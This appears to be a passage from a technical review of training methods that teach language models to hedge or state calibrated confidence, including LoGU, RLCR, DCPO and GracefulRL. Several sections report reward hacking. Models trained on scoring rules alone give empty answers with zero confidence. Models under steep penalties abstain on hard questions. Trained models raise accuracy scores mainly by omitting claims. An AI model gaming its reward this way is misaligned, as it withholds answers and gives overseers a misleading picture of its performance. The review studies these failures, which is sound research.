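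The contradictions probably arise because GPT-4o revises each claim separately and then has to fit them all into one text. The doubt about diplomacy may instead come from the fact-check. The paper describes only two outcomes for it, so a claim that the passages neither support nor refute has to count as one or the other.

### The two losses

The SFT stage uses only positive revisions. Its loss is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens:

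loss = −(1/T) × sum over tokens of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss excludes the question's tokens, so the model learns to write the answer but not to reproduce the question.

The DPO stage starts from the model that SFT produced and keeps a frozen copy as the reference. For a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, the loss is

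loss = −log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

Here r₁ is the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, r₂ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, β limits how far the model may move from the reference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer's probability did not change and the rejected answer became a hundredth as probable.

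Each question has three versions of its answer. The positive revision ranks above the original, which ranks above the negative revision, so there are three possible pairs: positive over original, original over negative, and positive over negative. For the answer with eight supported and four refuted claims, the versions contain:

| Version | True, stated plainly | False, stated plainly | Hedges on false claims | Hedges on true claims |
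|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive revision | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Original | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative revision | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

None of the preference pairs differs only in which claims are hedged. The positive revision has fewer false claims than the original or the negative revision, and the original has far more true claims than the negative revision. A model could therefore lower its loss considerably by stating more true claims and fewer false ones, without learning which claims to hedge. In a cleaner pair, both answers would contain the same 12 claims, but one would hedge false claims and the other would hedge true ones.

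The pairs also don't separate uncertainty suppression from uncertainty misalignment. When the positive revision is paired with the original, the preferred answer has hedges and the rejected one has none, so DPO rewards hedging itself and continues to train the model to hedge, as the SFT stage did.

### Data and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues drew their training questions from three datasets. Bios contains requests for biographies of people of varying fame, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has 7,917 entities that users mentioned in chatbot conversations. The table gives the number of training examples for each model.

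| Stage | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 7,970 | 29,160 | 1,548 | 38,678 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 3,555 | 19,096 | 911 | 23,562 |
| Llama3-8B, SFT | 8,475 | 27,365 | 1,417 | 37,257 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 3,933 | 19,096 | 851 | 23,880 |

About three-quarters of the SFT examples and four-fifths of the DPO pairs come from LongFact, where both models were already about 86% accurate. The main tests use the same three datasets as training, so they measure how well the method works on familiar kinds of question.

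The researchers trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. With the rank of 8 used here, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Both stages together took less than three and a half hours per model on eight A100 GPUs.

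Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which control how information moves between positions in the text. Earlier research had found that a model stores much of its factual knowledge in its multilayer perceptron layers. They reasoned that leaving those layers alone would let them change how the model expresses the limits of its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. This precaution is sensible, but they did not test it by training all the layers for comparison. Changing the attention layers can also affect which stored facts the model retrieves.

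### Results on three datasets

Yang and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones prompted in four ways. Unc-Zero is an instruction to hedge when unsure. Unc-Few adds ten example answers, and Pair-Few gives a good and a bad answer to each example question. With Self-Refine, the model writes a draft and then revises the claims it is unsure of.

The tables give FA (the percentage of plain claims that are right), UA (the percentage of hedges that are justified) and the average number of false claims per answer. Each cell lists the results for Bios, LongFact and WildHallu, in that order. The latest version of the paper calls UA "uncertain precision".

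| Mistral-7B | FA | UA | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 / 86.2 / 71.5 | – | 27.9 / 4.55 / 8.31 |
| Unc-Zero | 43.6 / 88.5 / 75.4 | 76.6 / 29.9 / 48.6 | 22.3 / 1.85 / 5.20 |
| Unc-Few | 41.7 / 85.6 / 72.6 | 74.8 / 32.4 / 57.3 | 22.8 / 5.58 / 10.1 |
| Pair-Few | 40.3 / 86.1 / 73.4 | 66.7 / 35.1 / 51.6 | 25.9 / 5.08 / 9.80 |
| Self-Refine | 38.3 / 86.2 / 72.4 | 57.4 / 42.4 / 50.6 | 27.2 / 4.61 / 8.29 |
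| SFT | 54.5 / 88.6 / 79.2 | 77.1 / 43.5 / 51.1 | 11.4 / 3.21 / 5.73 |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.4 / 91.3 / 84.4 | 80.7 / 54.6 / 61.8 | 6.54 / 2.09 / 3.49 |

| Llama3-8B | FA | UA | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9 / 85.5 / 74.4 | – | 20.4 / 7.45 / 6.24 |
| Unc-Zero | 53.8 / 89.3 / 78.7 | 65.4 / 30.4 / 45.8 | 14.9 / 2.67 / 3.29 |
| Unc-Few | 58.7 / 88.3 / 80.2 | 69.1 / 40.6 / 48.6 | 11.7 / 4.01 / 3.44 |
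| Pair-Few | 60.6 / 86.7 / 84.0 | 46.3 / 42.2 / 48.1 | 9.86 / 4.78 / 2.33 |
| Self-Refine | 51.8 / 85.0 / 77.0 | 40.5 / 27.2 / 28.7 | 18.8 / 6.38 / 5.13 |
| SFT | 58.5 / 87.5 / 78.9 | 69.7 / 44.8 / 44.6 | 11.5 / 4.53 / 5.37 |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.4 / 91.5 / 86.0 | 70.9 / 47.5 / 52.8 | 4.84 / 2.36 / 2.68 |

The two stages together gave the highest FA and UA for both models on all three datasets. For Llama, SFT alone gave a slightly lower FA than Unc-Few on every dataset, so training on 37,000 examples did no better by this measure than putting ten examples in the prompt. Most of the advantage over prompting came from the DPO stage, although DPO without SFT produced less accurate hedges.

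UA again has to be compared with chance. If the original error rate is a fair estimate of how much the model doesn't know, random hedging would give Mistral a UA of about 61% on Bios, 14% on LongFact and 29% on WildHallu. The trained model's UA was higher by about 20, 41 and 33 percentage points respectively. Its hedges were therefore most selective on LongFact, although UA was lowest there and nearly half of the hedges fell on facts that the original model could supply when asked.

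Training also made the models' hedges more specific. Dates accounted for 26% of the trained Mistral's hedges on Bios and 39% of the trained Llama's, while vague hedges about someone's personal life almost disappeared.

The comparison with prompting may overstate the advantage of the trained models. The paper prints one of the ten examples for Unc-Few, about a Kenyan health platform, and the answer contains no hedge. In the Pair-Few version, the good answer is just a shorter account of the company than the bad one. The printed example for Self-Refine likewise removes a drug lord's birth date without expressing doubt about it. If the other examples were similar, these prompts taught the model to say less rather than to hedge.

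### How much of the gain is omission

FA ignores hedges, so a false claim that disappears improves the score as much as one that becomes a hedge. Deleting every hedge from the trained model's answers would leave its FA exactly the same. To see how much the model gained by hedging, one has to look at the number of claims. The paper gives these averages for Mistral:

| Dataset and version | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Tokens |
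|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios, original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 401 |
| Bios, SFT | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 277 |
| Bios, SFT then DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 256 |
| LongFact, original | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | 283 |
| LongFact, SFT | 24.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 283 |
| LongFact, SFT then DPO | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 278 |
| WildHallu, original | 20.8 | 8.3 | – | 212 |
| WildHallu, SFT | 21.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 268 |
| WildHallu, SFT then DPO | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 267 |

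On biographies, the trained Mistral model makes about 21 fewer false claims per answer but adds only 6.3 hedges. Even if every hedge replaced a false claim, about 15 false claims, or 70% of the reduction, would have been removed without a hedge. The answers also contain 5.4 fewer true claims. If Mistral had turned 6.3 of its false claims into hedges and changed nothing else, FA would have risen from 38.8% to about 45%. The rest of the rise to 65.4% comes from leaving claims out.

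The ratio rule makes this outcome likely. An average biography by the original Mistral has 17.7 true claims, so with a set to 0.2, only about 4.4 of its 27.9 false claims can become hedges. The other 23.5 are removed. If the training biographies resembled the test ones, SFT taught the model to write biographies about half as long, with most of the errors deleted and nothing to show where they had been. The SFT stage accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in false claims on this dataset, even though its purpose was to fix suppression. The DPO stage made a better trade-off, removing another 4.9 false claims and adding 2.5 hedges while losing 1.3 true claims.

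The results were most favourable on WildHallu. False claims fell by 4.8 and hedges rose by 4.5, while true claims fell by only 1.9 and the answers became longer. On LongFact, the model lost 6.6 true claims and 2.5 false ones. It made few errors there to begin with, so most of the claims it dropped were true.

Yang and colleagues don't regard the shorter biographies as a drawback, because the originals contained so many errors. That is reasonable for readers who would have believed the errors. But they also write that the method keeps answers comprehensive, which is roughly true of Mistral on WildHallu and less so elsewhere.

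It holds even less well for Llama. The paper gives no claim counts for that model, but they follow from the main results, since

right claims = wrong claims × FA/(1 − FA)

This formula reproduces the printed counts for Mistral. For Llama, it gives a fall in true claims from 22.0 to 12.1 on Bios, 43.9 to 25.4 on LongFact, and 18.1 to 16.5 on WildHallu. On LongFact, training therefore removed about 18 true claims per answer from Llama's output, along with five false ones.

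The same calculation explains the two cases where prompting led to fewer false claims than training. With Unc-Zero, Mistral made about 14 true claims per LongFact answer, half as many as without the prompt. With Pair-Few, Llama made about 12 per WildHallu answer, down from 18. Here too, errors fell because the models left claims out, and the prompted models made fewer true claims than the trained ones.

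A later experiment by the same team left models little opportunity to omit facts, because each request in its benchmark, UNCLE, lists the facts that the answer must cover. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B with a similar two-stage recipe and compared them with the same models without this training, prompted to hedge. FA barely changed for Mistral, from 52.7% to 53.3%, and fell for Llama, from 58.0% to 51.5%.

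The models did learn to hedge. The share of unknown facts that they hedged rose from 2% to 38% for Mistral and from 1% to 41% for Llama. But the share of known facts that they stated correctly fell from 79% to 62% and from 82% to 58%. The paper's percentages imply the following totals for every 100 facts in the requests:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompt only | 52 | 46 | 2 |
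| Mistral-7B, trained | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama3-8B, prompt only | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B, trained | 38 | 36 | 26 |

For each wrong statement removed, Mistral's output lost about one correct statement and Llama's lost more than three. About 40% of the new hedges fell on facts that UNCLE's test classed as known to the models. Because that test is lenient, some of these hedges are more justified than they appear, but this doesn't affect the count of correct and wrong statements.

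These results also cast some doubt on the idea that training only the attention layers leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. Hedges explain most of the fall in correctly stated known facts, but not all of it for Llama, because the share of known facts that Llama got wrong rose from about 17% to 25%. Some of these may be omissions, if the judge marked missing facts as incorrect. Mistral's share stayed at about 19%.

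Any method that rewards accuracy in long answers risks encouraging omission. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes early runs in which an eight-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for factual support. Within a few steps of RL, its answers became much shorter, because saying less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. The researchers then applied a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge. LoGU has no equivalent safeguard, and its preferred answers often have claims removed.

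### Human ratings at 20% and 60%

Yang and colleagues also trained two versions of Mistral-7B with different target shares of hedges, setting a to 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. They compared both with the original model and with one prompted to hedge. Three computer science graduates from outside the project rated the answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency, each from 1 to 5.

The raters found the 20% version the most helpful, and its ratings varied less from answer to answer. It was slightly less fluent than the original. The 60% version was noticeably worse on both scales. They reported that a well-chosen hedge could draw attention to important information that the model lacked, such as a birth date in a biography.

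The ratio rule may explain why 60% worked badly. With a at 0.6, the multiplier a/(1 − a) is 1.5, so the average Mistral biography could contain 17.7 true claims and about 26.6 hedges. Almost no false claim would be dropped, but the reader would see more hedges than facts. In the answer with eight supported and four refuted claims, all four refuted claims would become hedges, making up only a third of the text. The target is an upper limit, which the revised answer reaches only if the original has enough errors.

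When a model knows little about a subject, a low limit therefore hides most of its ignorance, and a high limit makes the answer tiresome to read. A single sentence admitting this ignorance might serve the reader better, but Yang and colleagues consider such general statements too vague to count as accurate expressions of uncertainty.

The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence of how helpful ordinary users would find the answers. Raters saw each claim highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, whereas users have to work out from the text alone which claims to trust. The instructions told raters to judge helpfulness by the proportions of the three, and said that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points. Raters who follow such instructions will prefer answers with fewer false claims, which the automatic scores had already measured. The instructions may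 also be why the raters agreed so closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### False claims and doubtful claims

LoGU labels claims by whether they are false, regardless of whether the model doubts them. As with other labels taken from an answer key, this means that a false date is hedged even if Mistral gives it every time, while a lucky guess is left as a plain statement.

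Eikema and colleagues avoid this with FUT, which takes its labels from agreement among the model's own samples. Tao and colleagues do the same in their fine-tuning experiment. They sample ten answers to each question, estimate uncertainty from how much the answers vary in meaning, and convert the estimate into one of five levels. They then train the model to produce a sentence that expresses that level. They chose SFT over DPO because they wanted the model to express its internal uncertainty rather than pick a preferred tone.

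That objection has less force against LoGU, where the answers in a pair differ in content and not just in tone. But it does identify a gap in the preference stage, which ranks answers by factual quality without reference to the model's own confidence. Yang and colleagues write that the DPO stage teaches the model to hedge only when it may make a mistake. The rise in UA supports this by the factual standard, since more of the hedges fall on facts that the original model gets wrong. They did not test the faithful standard, so the trained model may be relying on cues such as how obscure a person is.

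One of the researchers' examples shows that the model can still hedge on a correct fact after both stages. Asked about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, the original Mistral correctly gave his birth year as 27 BC. After SFT, the model hedged on the date instead. The researchers present the answer after DPO as an improvement that keeps the correct facts. That answer does replace a false account of his parents with a hedge, but it also gives the year as 27 BC and then adds, "I am not sure when exactly this event occurred."

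### GPT-4o as builder and judge

GPT-4o checks both the claims used to build the training data and the claims in the trained model's answers, so its mistakes can raise the model's score. If GPT-4o tends to reject a certain kind of true claim, such as the one about Leibniz and diplomacy, the model learns to avoid or hedge such claims and scores higher for doing so.

The retrieved passages limit this problem, since GPT-4o doesn't have to rely on its own memory, and random errors by the judge would not favour the trained model. An independent judge would still have been a useful check. UNCLE provides a partial check, since GPT-4o is again the judge but compares each statement with an answer from Wikidata. The improvement in FA largely disappears on UNCLE. UNCLE also specifies which facts an answer must cover, so the results don't show whether this reflects less omission, stricter judgment or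 both.

### Doubt without degrees

Every claim in LoGU is either stated plainly or hedged. Yang and colleagues defend this choice over percentages by arguing that users would understand a claim to be risky whether its chance of error was 10% or 50%, that people may not know what to make of the difference between 60% and 80%, and that a long text full of percentages would be tiring to read.

The last two points are fair, and Liu and Cohan's results also favour a simple division. The first is less convincing, because a reader with time to check three claims out of 20 would want to start with the weakest, and a claim with a 10% chance of error may not need a hedge. The two-way division also requires a cutoff between plain and hedged claims, but the pipeline never sets one. It marks each claim according to whether it was false, so the model's cutoff emerges from training, and a developer can't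 adjust it for a medical question or a film quiz.

Most of the hedges also leave out the doubtful detail, whereas "He died in 1716, but I'm only about 60% sure" would keep the detail and indicate the risk. LoGU's preference pairs can't teach a model to choose that number, because they only identify the better of two answers. A proper scoring rule measures how far 60% is from the model's actual success rate.

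## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach a model how much confidence to state in an answer. A program checks the answer against a key and grades the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, and the grade becomes part of the reward. This works only on questions with checkable answers. Nearly all the experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters.

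### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Each answer earns

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states a confidence p. The answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

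q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which costs nothing when p = q and something everywhere else. The best confidence is therefore the true chance of being right, and it earns q². For an answer with a 40% chance:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average | Average under plain correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
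| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A plain correctness reward pays 0.4 whatever number the model states, so it gives no reason to state an honest one.

The model also still earns more on average by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. If its stated confidence is accurate, its average reward is q², so an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

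RLCR trains models towards factual calibration. A model that always gives 1726 for Leibniz's death with full confidence loses a point each time. The model can't determine q for a single question, but over many questions it gets the most reward by stating the success rate of answers it treats as similar. RLCR lets the model form these groups of answers itself, whereas Lin and colleagues had to fix them in advance when they labelled GPT-3's arithmetic answers.

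### Results on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on two datasets. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The second dataset had 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

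The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence score between 0 and 1. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RL, which rewarded only correctness, and with a second seven-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the ordinary RL model's answers were right. The mathematics figures are averages over three datasets.

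| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary RL and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics, ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
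| Mathematics, ordinary RL and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

RLCR was less than one percentage point less accurate than ordinary RL on both tests, and it greatly reduced calibration error. Ordinary RL also reduced calibration error compared with the base model, but only because more of the answers were right. On HotpotQA, the ordinary RL model's Brier score equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence in every answer, and its AUROC shows that its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

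Most of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence overall. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.235. The drop from 0.37 to 0.235 therefore doesn't require distinguishing weak answers from strong ones, and only the further drop to 0.21 does. The AUROC of 0.69 confirms that the model learned to make this distinction to some extent. On mathematics, the separate second model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones considerably better, but using it requires running two large models.

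RLCR does worse on the same check with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 under ordinary RL to 0.09, but the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant confidence would achieve. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than a constant confidence would achieve. AUROC was 0.58 for both models.

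The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary RL model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also made the model's confidences more consistent with each other. When the model gave several different answers to one HotpotQA question across samples, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should if only one answer can be right.

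### When a wrong answer pays better

The RLCR reward needs its correctness term, even though the Brier score already rewards honest confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the term, starting from the model that ordinary RL had made 63% accurate, accuracy fell to zero. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its Brier score and calibration error perfect.

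When the Brier score is the only reward, a model that honestly states its probability q of being correct receives −q(1 − q) on average. This is −0.24 for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct and about −0.05 for one with a 95% chance. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, receives the maximum reward of 0. The model could also receive 0 with an answer that is certain to be right, but it can do that on very few questions, while it can give a nonsense answer to any of them.

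*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rewards on several datasets. One was the log score, which gives ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with each reward. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source passages at random, so the model must answer some questions from memory.

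| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
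| Correctness and log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |

With either score alone, accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any dataset or level of difficulty. Adding a correctness reward is not always enough, either. Tan and colleagues show that an honest model gains from becoming more accurate only where a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one at the confidence it states. If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier score, the difference between the two payments is

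1 − k(1 − 2p)

At zero confidence this equals 1 − k, so the reward is safe for any weight up to 1. RLCR uses a weight of exactly 1, so a developer can't simply double the Brier term to get better calibration. With a weight of 2, giving up earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With correctness plus the full log score, the threshold is about 65%.

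The losses in accuracy match those thresholds. On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On plain HotpotQA, where the model usually had a fair chance of answering correctly, it made almost no difference. The trained models gave replies such as "Unknown" with confidence 0. This could be hard to notice in practice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model gives up on the hardest questions.

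Damani and colleagues also trained a model on correctness plus the log score and saw no collapse, with 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA. But their test questions kept both relevant paragraphs, so giving up would seldom have earned a higher reward. In an artificial guessing task with more uncertainty, the same reward led their model to give an invalid answer nearly every time.

### The shape of the penalty

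Kalai and colleagues proposed that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points when the instructions name a confidence threshold t. Tan and colleagues show that the same scoring rule can be used to reward stated confidence. A grader can treat a stated confidence of p as a decision to answer at every threshold below p and abstain at every one above it. Averaged over all thresholds with equal weight, a right answer then earns p and a wrong one earns p + ln(1 − p). Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) instead yields exactly the RLCR reward, which therefore gives less weight to the highest thresholds.

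The two versions penalize errors in stated confidence differently. For an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, RLCR subtracts 0.04 on average whether the model states 60% or 20%. The equally weighted version subtracts 0.043 for stating 60% and 0.027 for stating 20%, so a model that misstates its confidence loses less by going too low, which might suit medical questions. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards of this kind produced less overconfident models, but the equally weighted version also reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. In theory, giving up should never have increased the reward under that version, so a reward with the right optimum can evidently still train a model badly.

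The same difficulty arises with the simpler scheme of giving a fixed partial reward for "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 40%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard RL algorithm could instead train a model to abstain on every problem. Once nearly all sampled replies are abstentions, almost no right answers are left to reinforce, so the training signal that might reverse the trend shrinks towards zero.

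Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the chance of being right and the chance of not being wrong. Because the logarithm is steep near zero, a rare right answer has a large effect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a four-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 79.1% when told always to answer and 8.9% when told to be careful, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Arora and colleagues also report more right answers and a lower error rate than an RLCR model that abstained below a chosen confidence. However, the cautious model abstained on at least 73% of the problems, so most users would have received no answer, whereas an RLCR model could have given them a guess with a low confidence score.

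### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Damani and colleagues proved that their reward has no trade-off between accuracy and calibration at its optimum. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that there is a trade-off during training, before the model reaches that optimum. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, is right three times, and states about 90% confidence each time, slightly more when it is right. To raise accuracy, training makes the three right responses more probable. Those responses state higher confidence, so average confidence also rises. But the model is already overconfident, and better calibration requires average confidence to fall. Improving calibration would therefore make the same three responses less probable.

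The proof assumes that the model is overconfident, that its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and that each complete response has a fixed confidence. The last assumption excludes an easy way to avoid the conflict, which is to keep the answer and change the confidence stated after it.

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), relies on that possibility. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separator, then its confidence. The tokens before the separator receive only a correctness reward and those after it only a calibration reward, so training the confidence does not directly reinforce or discourage the reasoning. The calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of this answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in the group. With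 equal weights and three of eight answers right, the target is 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. Including the group's share makes the target less noisy than the answer's result alone.

Unlike RLCR's, this calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is based on distance, so a model unsure of the target scores best by stating the target's median instead of its average. In the example, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to state a confidence of 0.19, about half its true success rate of 0.375. Ma and colleagues' theorem on DCPO's calibration assumes a proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

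They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The averages were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with combined updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the best accuracy of ordinary RL and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The last row is the most direct support for separating the two goals, because recombining the updates lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error.

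The evidence that RLCR damages accuracy is weaker than the headline gap of 4.3 points suggests. Compared with the ordinary RL model that also stated its confidence, RLCR lost 0.9 points on average and did better on three of the five tests. It did worse on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, so the larger loss, from 40.0% to 32.8%, amounts to about two problems. The results on code are more consistent, and RLCR scored below ordinary RL on all three tests. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ordinary RL solved 32.0%, RLCR 26.7% and DCPO 31.4%.

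Damani and colleagues had tried a form of separation, which performed worse than RLCR. They took the model trained with ordinary RL and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence number. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the two goals may reinforce each other, or that ordinary RL leaves a model poorly prepared to learn about confidence. DCPO trains both parts at once, which may be why it avoids the problem. The conflict between the goals therefore seems real in some settings, especially on hard problems, but small or absent in others.

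### Rewarding what a reader can infer

All of these rewards require a single answer and a single confidence number, which long-form text such as a biography doesn't have. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead scored the forecasts a reader makes from the text. Their model, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on a subject and can express confidence in any form. A second model, standing in for a human reader, uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the true answer, and the result is the reward for the paragraph.

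Suppose the question is when Leibniz died. If the paragraph gives 1726 without hedging, the reader puts nearly all its probability on the wrong year and the paragraph scores badly. If it reads "I think he died in 1716, but it may have been 1726", the reader splits its probability between the two years and the score improves. A paragraph that omits the date also scores badly unless the reader can work it out without help. The reward therefore discourages the omissions that inflated LoGU's accuracy, at least for facts the questions cover.

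This reward scores a hedge by the forecast a simulated reader makes from it, so "probably" and "70%" score equally if they lead to the same forecast. It depends on the simulated reader interpreting such words as people do, but people disagree about what they mean. A model could also learn phrases that the simulated reader interprets correctly but people would misunderstand.

### A score at the end or a marker on the way

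In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo and colleagues compared two ways for a model to signal uncertainty. The model can give a confidence score after its answer, which is too late to change that answer, or insert an "uncertain" marker while it is still reasoning. A surrounding program can respond to either signal by searching for documents and letting the model try again.

A right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². Since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)², this is the same reward as RLCR's. On factual questions, accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence of 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Strongly overconfident errors, which the paper defines as wrong answers with a confidence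 above 0.7, fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%.

For the marker, the reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the marker appears:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

If a response has probability q of being correct, its expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. Provided the marker does not change the answer, inserting it raises the expected reward whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%. The scheme therefore teaches a single cutoff, which a developer could move by changing the four reward values. Correct answers always receive a higher reward than wrong ones, so the scheme does not encourage deliberate errors. An extra penalty applies if the marker appears more than twice.

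After training, the markers appeared throughout the responses, not just near the end. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably not because the model knew more. The program reads the answer from a final line, which the original model wrote only 58.9% of the time and the trained model 99.9% of the time. When the original model did write that line, it was right about 30% of the time, so the improvement may come entirely from formatting.

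To decide when to search, Guo and colleagues added a probe that predicts from the activations around the first marker whether the answer will be wrong. On a development set, this combination sent 576 of the trained model's 653 wrong answers (88%) to retrieval, compared with 128 of 848 for the original model. Wrong answers accounted for 83% of the searches it triggered. This is only somewhat better than searching at random, which would reach about 70% because the model gets around 70% of questions wrong. The main gain is that the combination misses far fewer errors. Guo and colleagues report that retrieval triggered by either signal can improve the final answer, but the 88% counts every wrong answer that triggered a search, whether or not the search corrected it.

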